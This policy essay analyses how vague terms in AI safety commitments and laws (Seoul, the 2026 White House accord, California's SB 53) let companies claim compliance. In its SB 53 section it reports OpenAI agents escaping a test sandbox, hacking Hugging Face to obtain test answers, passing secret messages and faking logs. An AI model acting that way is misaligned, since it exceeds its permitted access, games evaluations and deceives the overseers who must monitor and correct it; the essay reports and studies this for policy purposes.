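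It is less clear whether practice is still narrowing the meaning. Between METR's two comparisons, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, while Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation". The two categories aren't identical, but they are similar enough that the companies seem to have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's earlier rule also allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after protections. Under its newer rule, it won't deploy a model with "high" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Both rules call for judgment, but it is harder to check a decision against the newer one. In 2026, Anthropic made its research threshold more exact but weakened its promise to pause.

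In March 2025, after the French summit, METR noted that there was still no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, a disagreement the loose wording in Seoul had left open. Nine months between comparisons is a short time, and companies might still settle on common thresholds, but there is no general reason to expect that. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) studied a business school where ambiguity about goals helped groups with different interests act together, at least temporarily, but the groups didn't converge on a common interest. The school is only one case, but it shows that people can cooperate under a vague goal without agreeing on what it means.

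### Would the companies have converged anyway?

Much of this convergence came before Seoul, which is the biggest problem for the argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the time of the summit, and METR's table lists nine elements it had first found in those three. The companies didn't need a common phrase to converge, since each had chosen its own name for its framework. They were building similar technology, worried about similar dangers and could read each other's work.

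Companies had also made promises together before. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023 were meant to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to write down their practices and make them look like everyone else's, even without a shared phrase to agree on. In Seoul, the signatories affirmed that they would follow "current best practices", such as red teaming and protecting model weights, so they were partly agreeing to things the industry already recognised as good practice.

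A more precise text might have worked too. Nine of the twelve frameworks joined METR's comparison between August 2024 and March 2025, and the French summit fell in that period. This timing suggests that the deadline, one of the few exact parts of the commitments, was a major reason companies published frameworks. If companies could accept an exact date, they might have accepted exact rules about what to publish. "Publish each threshold, the test you use for it and your latest score" is a precise demand, but it doesn't set a level of strictness. In the invented negotiation, both companies could sign it, with the cautious one publishing an 8 and the relaxed one a 2. Grinnell ran the museum in a similar way, with exact labels and no agreement about their purpose.

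The best reply is that the argument is about reluctant companies such as Meta, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind never needed persuading. After Seoul, Meta went from an answer with no thresholds to a framework with a condition for stopping development. In terms of the invented example, Meta looks like a company that would otherwise have stayed below 3. Exact rules about publication might also have driven some companies away. The Seoul signatories evidently cared about disclosure as well as strictness, because they kept the right to withhold "sensitive commercial information" when the harm from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.

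This reply makes it plausible that loose wording brought in more companies, but it is less convincing about how much those companies changed. Meta bases its thresholds on how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability might not count if a rival's model already offers it. Meta may also have written its framework because it expected regulation, in which case it might have written much the same document without going to Seoul.

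Earlier drafts of the commitments and a record of who objected to what would be better evidence than the final text. If Meta or Zhipu had refused to sign a draft with fixed thresholds, that would be a strong reason to think the vagueness was necessary. If nobody ever proposed such a draft, the two governments may have settled for weaker commitments than the companies were willing to sign.

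## The argument that vague terms let companies claim compliance

Loose wording may have brought more companies to Seoul, but it also made the commitments easier to keep. Critics of voluntary commitments think this second effect is the important one. They argue that:

1. A promise has several reasonable readings.
2. The company acts on the cheapest one.
3. Outsiders give the company credit for a stricter one.
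4. Nobody can prove that the company broke its promise.

If all of this is true, a company can have a reputation for being careful while spending only what a careless developer would. Suppose it promises "regular independent testing" and pays a consultant to test its main model for two days every January. An insurer who reads the promise assumes that specialists test each new model before release. When a model that nobody tested does a lot of damage in June and the insurer complains, the company can truthfully reply that annual testing is regular.

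Better wording wouldn't prevent every failure. If the consultant never came, the company broke its promise however one reads it. If the company then suffered no consequences, the promise also lacked enforcement. Vague wording protects the company only when its conduct breaks the promise on some reasonable readings but not others.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar pattern. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that followed all its official rules might work badly, but one that dropped them would lose support. It therefore keeps the rules but lets daily work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and set goals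 that are easy to meet. As examples, Meyer and Rowan wrote that "hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and "schools produce students, not learning."

A company's safety framework would be decoupled in this sense if the people who set release dates never consulted it. Vague goals make decoupling easier, because people are more likely to check a precise goal. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupling as fraud, however. They thought it depended on people inside and outside the organisation assuming that everyone was acting in good faith.

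Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed they were paying attention to the law. Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how these structures spread, and argued that employers had helped decide what compliance meant. Employers tend to respond symbolically in this way when a law's wording is ambiguous, when it regulates procedures more than results, and when enforcement is weak.

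A symbolic office can still do some good, because its staff may take the job seriously and press for changes the employer never planned. So the existence of a safety committee at an AI company is weak evidence either way. It would be more useful to know whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

### What a listener can learn from the word "safe"

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from someone with a reason to exaggerate. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, one party knows something and sends a message to another, who acts after receiving it. The sender faces no direct penalty for lying.

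Suppose a company knows its model's safety, a number s between 0 and 1. A regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing from the company, the regulator forms an estimate a. The regulator wants an accurate estimate, so its loss is (a − s)². The company wants the estimate to be 0.05 too high, so its loss is (a − s − 0.05)².

Exact numbers don't work in this situation. If the regulator believed them, a company at 0.60 would report 0.65. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, and the company would add more, until the numbers meant nothing. A few broad categories can still be informative if they are wide enough that moving up to the next one would make the company look safer than it wants to look.

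A company exactly on the border between two categories must have no preference between them. The regulator's estimate for each category is that category's midpoint, so the estimate the company would like, 0.05 above the border, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category is therefore 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 wider than the one below it. With three categories, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 if w is about 0.13. With four, the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, so at most three messages are possible.

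| Message | True safety | Regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Needs work" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

"Safe" is the least informative message, since it covers more than half of the range. Messages become less informative the more a company wants to exaggerate. If it wanted an overestimate of 0.1, there would be only two distinct messages, with the border between them at 0.3. At 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from what the company said.

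The regulator's estimates in this model are right on average, because the regulator knows what sort of company calls its AI model safe. This counts against the claim that outsiders give companies too much credit. Careful companies lose out, since an AI model at 0.98 gets the same estimate as one at 0.48. They should want more convincing evidence than their own claims, such as an audit that a careless company couldn't pass.

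But the regulator has to know how much the company wants to exaggerate, and many real listeners don't. Someone who takes "safe" at face value will overrate a model at 0.48. For example, many people took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, even though the policy had an exception from the start.

The three messages in the model are coarse but not vague, because a regulator could know exactly where their borders lie. The economist Barton Lipman made this distinction in *Why Is Language Vague?* He argued that the common explanation for vague words, that nobody has time to be exact, justifies only coarse ones. "Tall" would be just as quick to say if it meant "at least 183 centimetres". He showed that if speaker and listener want the same thing, a vague language can't do better than the best precise one with the same number of words.

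That result doesn't cover people whose interests differ. In *Noisy Talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura added random errors to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that the errors could make both sides better off. Random error only roughly approximates vagueness, but their result suggests that precise language isn't always best when the speaker wants to exaggerate.

Company frameworks use both coarse and vague terms. A rating of "high" is coarse, but it would be precise if the company had a definite test for it. "Severe harm" is vague. If governments required exact boundaries for such terms, that would remove the vagueness, but companies would still have a reason to prefer a few broad categories and to make the most flattering one the widest.

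### The White House promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked an earlier set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight commitments, starting in July 2023, on subjects such as red teaming, marking AI-generated content and protecting model weights. The researchers turned these into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

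Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have kept their promise to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders. "Invest" sets no minimum, so even a small security budget might count. A company with excellent security could also score zero because it had published nothing about it. It might argue that describing its defences would help thieves. This is a good reason to withhold the details, but five companies evidently found something they could disclose.

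Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that never built such a model could have ignored much of the text without breaking any commitment, although a reader who saw its name on the list would probably have assumed that the text applied to it.

The study is mainly evidence about disclosure. That still matters to the critics' argument, because nobody can prove a breach without information. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. They also wanted future commitments to be more specific.

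The wide range of scores suggests that companies don't all choose the reading that is easiest to satisfy, at least on disclosure. But OpenAI's high score did not guarantee safety. In 2026 its models began hacking outside systems, months after its executives had dismissed internal warnings, according to a New York Times report that Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

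### Who delivered after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. A month later, METR's comparison covered twelve frameworks. It counted twenty signatories, so 60% had clearly published one.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR described their documents as similar but didn't include them in its comparison. If those documents count as frameworks, the share rises to 70%. The signatories had agreed on what a framework should cover, but not on how much a document could leave out and still count as one. Three of the twelve that METR compared had no capability thresholds, so a strict reader might exclude those as well. In these cases, whether a company complied depends on how the reader interprets vague wording.

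The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. They seem to have simply missed the deadline. Their one possible excuse was the definition of "frontier AI". A company whose models lagged well behind could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about, but it would then have to explain why it signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft in time for the February summit and planned to publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. The commitments carried no penalty, and xAI continued to release models. As with the late testing access after Bletchley, the promise was clear enough but lacked enforcement.

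A dispute about Google depended more on wording. Time magazine reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) that the lawmakers objected because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google published the details over the following weeks. It had earlier described the March version as experimental, and it told the lawmakers that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

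The signatories in Seoul promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments but set no deadline for publishing test results, so Google's reply is defensible. It is less convincing if the point of publishing results is to let people read them before they start using the model. A rule that companies must publish results on the day the public gets access, whatever they call the release, would have settled the dispute.

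### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

A company can publish its safety framework on time and still commit to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 judgments. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

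These scores are much lower than those in METR's comparison, which by December 2025 found about 82% of the elements it looked for. METR asked whether a framework covered a topic at all, while Stelling and colleagues looked for details. A company that says it will stop development if risks are unacceptable has a condition for halting, by METR's count. To do well on the 65 criteria, it would also have to explain how likely and how serious a harm must be to be unacceptable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this, partly because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable".

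Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is smallest for analysing risks, where even the best practices combined score only 28%. This supports the companies' usual defence that nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. The gap is largest for governance, where that defence is weaker because companies can copy established methods from other industries and don't need new science to appoint a risk officer. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

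Those governance scores mostly reflect missing promises rather than vague ones, and a company that never mentions internal audit hasn't misled anyone about it. The critics' argument applies better to the discretionary language. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. If such a company never pauses, outsiders can't show that it should have.

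Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose five companies each promise not to release a model that adds much to the danger from models already available. One of them releases a model that helps people attack power grids. The other four can then release equally dangerous models and keep their promise, because theirs add little further danger. The standard could keep weakening this way even if its wording were clear.

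The scores don't show whether any company broke a promise, because the study examined documents, not behaviour. A company might do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that scoring involves judgment. The criteria also aren't fully independent of the research team, since Siméon Campos, one of the critics of the name "responsible scaling" in 2023, co-wrote both the study and the proposal on which its criteria are based.

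Companies can fairly object that aviation had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point, and say the discretionary wording may be "pragmatic" given how uncertain the technology is. The combined score of 51% answers part of this objection, because it counts only practices that at least one company had already accepted. It doesn't show that one company could adopt all of them at once. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

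### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a new set of promises, titled both "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

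The accord's title can mislead readers who know the field, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord is just Trump's preferred name for AI. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord's promises concern frontier models, which the companies already sell.

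Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It would have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems. It would "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports.

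| Promise | A cheap way to keep it | What a reader might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls | Software that scans activity logs once a week | Controls that stop a model before it breaks in anywhere |
| An empowered internal team | Two employees who may write to their managers | A team that can halt a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | A firm that checks a few controls it helped to design | Specialists with wide access and no other ties to the company |
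| An independent board committee | Outside directors who read a summary | Directors who can overrule the chief executive |

The phrase "as intended" may matter more than "robust", although "robust" attracts attention because it is so obviously vague. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a scan to catch one in five break-ins, and it does, an honest auditor could report that the scan works as intended. A stricter definition of "robust" would help, as would requiring the auditor to also judge whether the controls are good enough.

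"Empower" is almost as open to interpretation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the same New York Times report about OpenAI, in which executives wanted faster testing and staff concerns about security went unheeded. The staff were able to raise those concerns, so whether they were "empowered" depends on whether the word means being able to speak or being able to stop something.

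Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complained that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The complaint is correct, though Desai's firm would benefit from stricter rules. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

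The accord meets all three of Edelman's conditions for a symbolic response. Its key words are open to interpretation. It calls for controls, teams and committees but sets no limit on the risk a company may take. It has no means of enforcement. The accord still has some value, because a company that had no internal audit of its safety measures would have to start one. All six signatories are among the companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, and independent oversight was one of the main things those frameworks lacked.

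Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the signatories wouldn't have to change much, because they were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The wording seems to have misled few observers. Rugaber and colleagues reported complaints about the vague language on the day of the signing, and Londoño welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted questions it left open. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners who know what a company wants can discount what it says.

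### Enforcement, and what has followed

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. It is hard to see how they would police each other, because the auditors' reports go to each company's own board and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. A breach might stay hidden even if the accord defined every term exactly.

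Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that Clayton would help run a working group on the accord and that attendees at the meeting hadn't discussed any new laws or rules. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", but didn't say what they would do about either.

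The government may have more influence than this suggests. A Senate bill would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has a reason to take its promises to them seriously, even when no law requires it to. But this pressure depends on what officials happen to want, and outsiders can't easily tell when officials have used it.

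On 3 December the task force met the companies and set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. These dates address one of the main complaints about the September text, but Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

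The new wording is also ambiguous. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that the auditor monitors the models or that only the team does. In Stan's headline the auditors do the monitoring, while in the same article's table the internal team does. In September the auditor's task was to assess the controls, which is narrower than monitoring the models.

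The September text also covered models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. If a company's models have already broken out of several tests, another breakout may be unintended but not very unexpected. The officials probably meant the same thing by both words, but a company that wanted to save money could still ask which one applied.

The companies mainly reply that the accord is only a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", according to Duball. Amodei also called it a start, and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law.

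The December dates give this reply some support, since the companies accepted firmer terms within about two months. But so far only the timetable has become more exact. "Robust", "empower" and "independent" are no better defined than they were in September, and the minimum standards due in January are "internal", so each company can presumably write its own.

Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord, although he said the company leaders had drafted it together. Either way, the people who would have to keep the promises had a large part in wording them. The gaps are less likely to be the result of sloppy drafting when the drafters benefit from them. But six rivals may also have had only a few days to agree and written down what they could. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner only the week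 before.

The first deadlines fall on 31 December, so no company can have missed one yet. A company with no auditor by then will have broken its promise, however the promise is read, but a company that has hired the firm that designed its controls, for a short review that nobody outside will see, can say that it complied.

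## What happens when laws and standards define the terms

The September accord neither defines its terms nor penalises companies that break it, but a law can do both, as the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, does for frontier AI. The legislators observed that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Since 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer has had to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework. A company that ignored its own framework used to risk mainly its reputation, but in California it now also risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

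### What California's definitions settle

California's SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to decide who must comply. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested computing power as a measure in 2023. The compute threshold is precise, but it excludes a model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations even if that model is better at designing pathogens than one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶.

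The legal definition of "catastrophic risk" mixes exact and vague words. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Suppose a model attacks the computers of 30 hospitals over a week and does $40 million of damage at each. The total is $1.2 billion, but it meets the property damage threshold only if the week counts as one incident.

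The law defines the framework loosely, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company has to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, and it makes most of the important choices itself.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The framework must cover thresholds | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
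| Outside assessors | The company must disclose how far it involved them | Whether to involve any |
| Protections | The framework must link them to test results | Which protections are enough |
| Changes to the framework | Publication within 30 days, with a justification | Whether to weaken it |
| Serious incidents | A report to the state within 15 days | Whether, in the first instance, an incident fits the definition |

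The legislators wrote that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. But a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" is similar to the phrase "if at all" in the Seoul commitments.

### One promise, before and after the law

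In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "high" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Before 2026, California's Attorney General could have challenged this promise under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices, but would have had to show that it was likely to mislead people. If the same promise appears in a framework under SB 53, breaking it is itself a violation.

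| What the company does with a "high" model | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it with no protections | A case only if the promise was misleading | Clear breach |
| Releases it with weak protections that its staff sincerely judged sufficient | Very hard to show a breach | Still hard to show |
| Releases it after its staff judged the protections insufficient | A case only if the promise was misleading | Probable breach, if the records come out |
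| Uses it only inside the company | No breach | No breach of this sentence |
| Deletes the promise, then releases it | Little a regulator could do | Lawful if the company publishes the change and a justification in time |

SB 53 has the most effect when a company acts against its own staff's judgment. The company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it can't retaliate against certain employees who report violations. But the law doesn't define "sufficiently", so a company with low standards can still meet them.

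The statute's 30-day rule also leaves unclear which version of a framework applies between a rewrite and its publication. A company might rewrite its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old published version was still in force on 2 March.

### Why Anthropic has two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

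SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep their voluntary policy separate from their legal framework. If one document served as both, a company could be fined for publishing a Risk Report late or for missing a goal it had described as ambitious, so a careful lawyer would advise Anthropic to promise less. With two documents, Anthropic can state its ambitions in the voluntary policy and include only what it is confident of doing in the legal framework. That may make the voluntary policy more informative, but readers can't assume that the better-known document is the enforceable one.

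The separation isn't complete, because SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how they manage catastrophic risk, even outside the legal framework. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that it had run a test it never ran, having a separate legal framework would be no defence. Missing a goal it had sincerely stated would be different, since SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption doesn't cover a company's failure to follow its legal framework.

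### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a bill that was stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways and narrower in others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which describes the bill before it became law, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. SB 53 has no such requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York, California and Illinois now use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

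Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Act uses the term "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in the class that poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter must write a "Safety and Security Framework", and the code specifies its contents in more detail than SB 53 does. Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it has to set measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Companies still choose where to set the tiers and argue for what level of risk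 is acceptable, the question METR found unsettled after the French summit.

### A breach that California's definition missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they inferred that it might have the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

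A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already examined the law's definition of a reportable incident element by element. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

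Each part of the fourth category leaves room for dispute:

- **Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but it came after the official had spoken.
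- **The evaluation.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to see whether models would deceive the company.
- **Catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest part to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so someone would have to argue that the attack showed a greater chance of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

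As Arnold and Llerena point out, an official often needs the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or increased risk, but the company has to report those details only if it did. Even then, the company has to give the state little more than a date, a short description and its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies. The EU code would probably have covered more, because its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models even if nobody is injured. It is less clear how far that promise applies to an unreleased model.

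OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, however, an incident falls into the reportable category of loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times, in the everyday sense, without any of those incidents meeting that legal definition.

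The statute defines "critical safety incident" twice. The theft of model weights counts in the reporting section if it leads to death or injury, and the whistleblower section also includes theft that leads to property damage. The second definition helps determine whom the law protects, because a "covered employee" is someone responsible for handling the risk of such incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises that category as quite narrow. An engineer who noticed a problem while working on something else might fall outside it, though other California laws may still protect them.

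### The lawsuits rely on older words

The lawsuits over the breach have so far relied mainly on general laws. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer access and fraud statutes. It claims that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If the case depends on a defined term, that term may be "knowingly", an old legal word applied here to software. A separate California law already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

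In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California sued OpenAI alone on 16 November. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces.

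The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of "robust monitoring" and secure testing environments while it failed to follow its own internal policies. No statute defines "robust monitoring", so a court may have to decide what an ordinary reader would have understood by it. OpenAI could be held to that meaning, which limits the protection it gets from vague wording. But a promise that a person would watch every test would have been easier to enforce, because American courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that nobody should rely on, and OpenAI may be able to argue that "robust" is one.

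The older law could also cost OpenAI more. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. A court might find far more than 400 if it counted each person the company misled as a separate violation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Calls for a standard vocabulary

Some researchers want the field to agree on its terms without waiting for courts or legislators. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, asked experts to rank the most useful work in AI security. Fourteen took part in a workshop that scored the proposals, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" came ninth among the ten most cost-effective priorities but wasn't among the ten most important. The experts apparently thought a shared vocabulary would be fairly easy to create and somewhat useful. Their scores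 are informed opinion and don't measure how much harm the present confusion does.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a stronger claim in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written in March 2023 and released as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that merging "safety" with "alignment" has let developers "abdicate safety". For example, engineers might require a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car could follow that rule perfectly and still cause a crash, so a separate safety rule would forbid it to cross into the lane if this forced other drivers to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

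The distinction is useful, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits it, because a model that helps someone build a weapon can pose such a risk even if it works as its developer intended. But Khlaaf's evidence that merging the terms does harm consists of conflicting definitions. A developer that skipped a risk assessment because it thought alignment was enough would be better evidence. The Hugging Face attack isn't a good example, because the agents also did something OpenAI hadn't intended.

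California, New York and Illinois have already tried a shared vocabulary on a small scale. Because they define a critical safety incident the same way, a company has to work out only once whether it must report one. The drawback is that all three definitions leave out the same kind of incident.

### What precision costs

When a rule sets an exact threshold, companies can design products to fall just below it. The best-known case in AI began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400. Nvidia could legally sell it there until the government rewrote the rule a year later.

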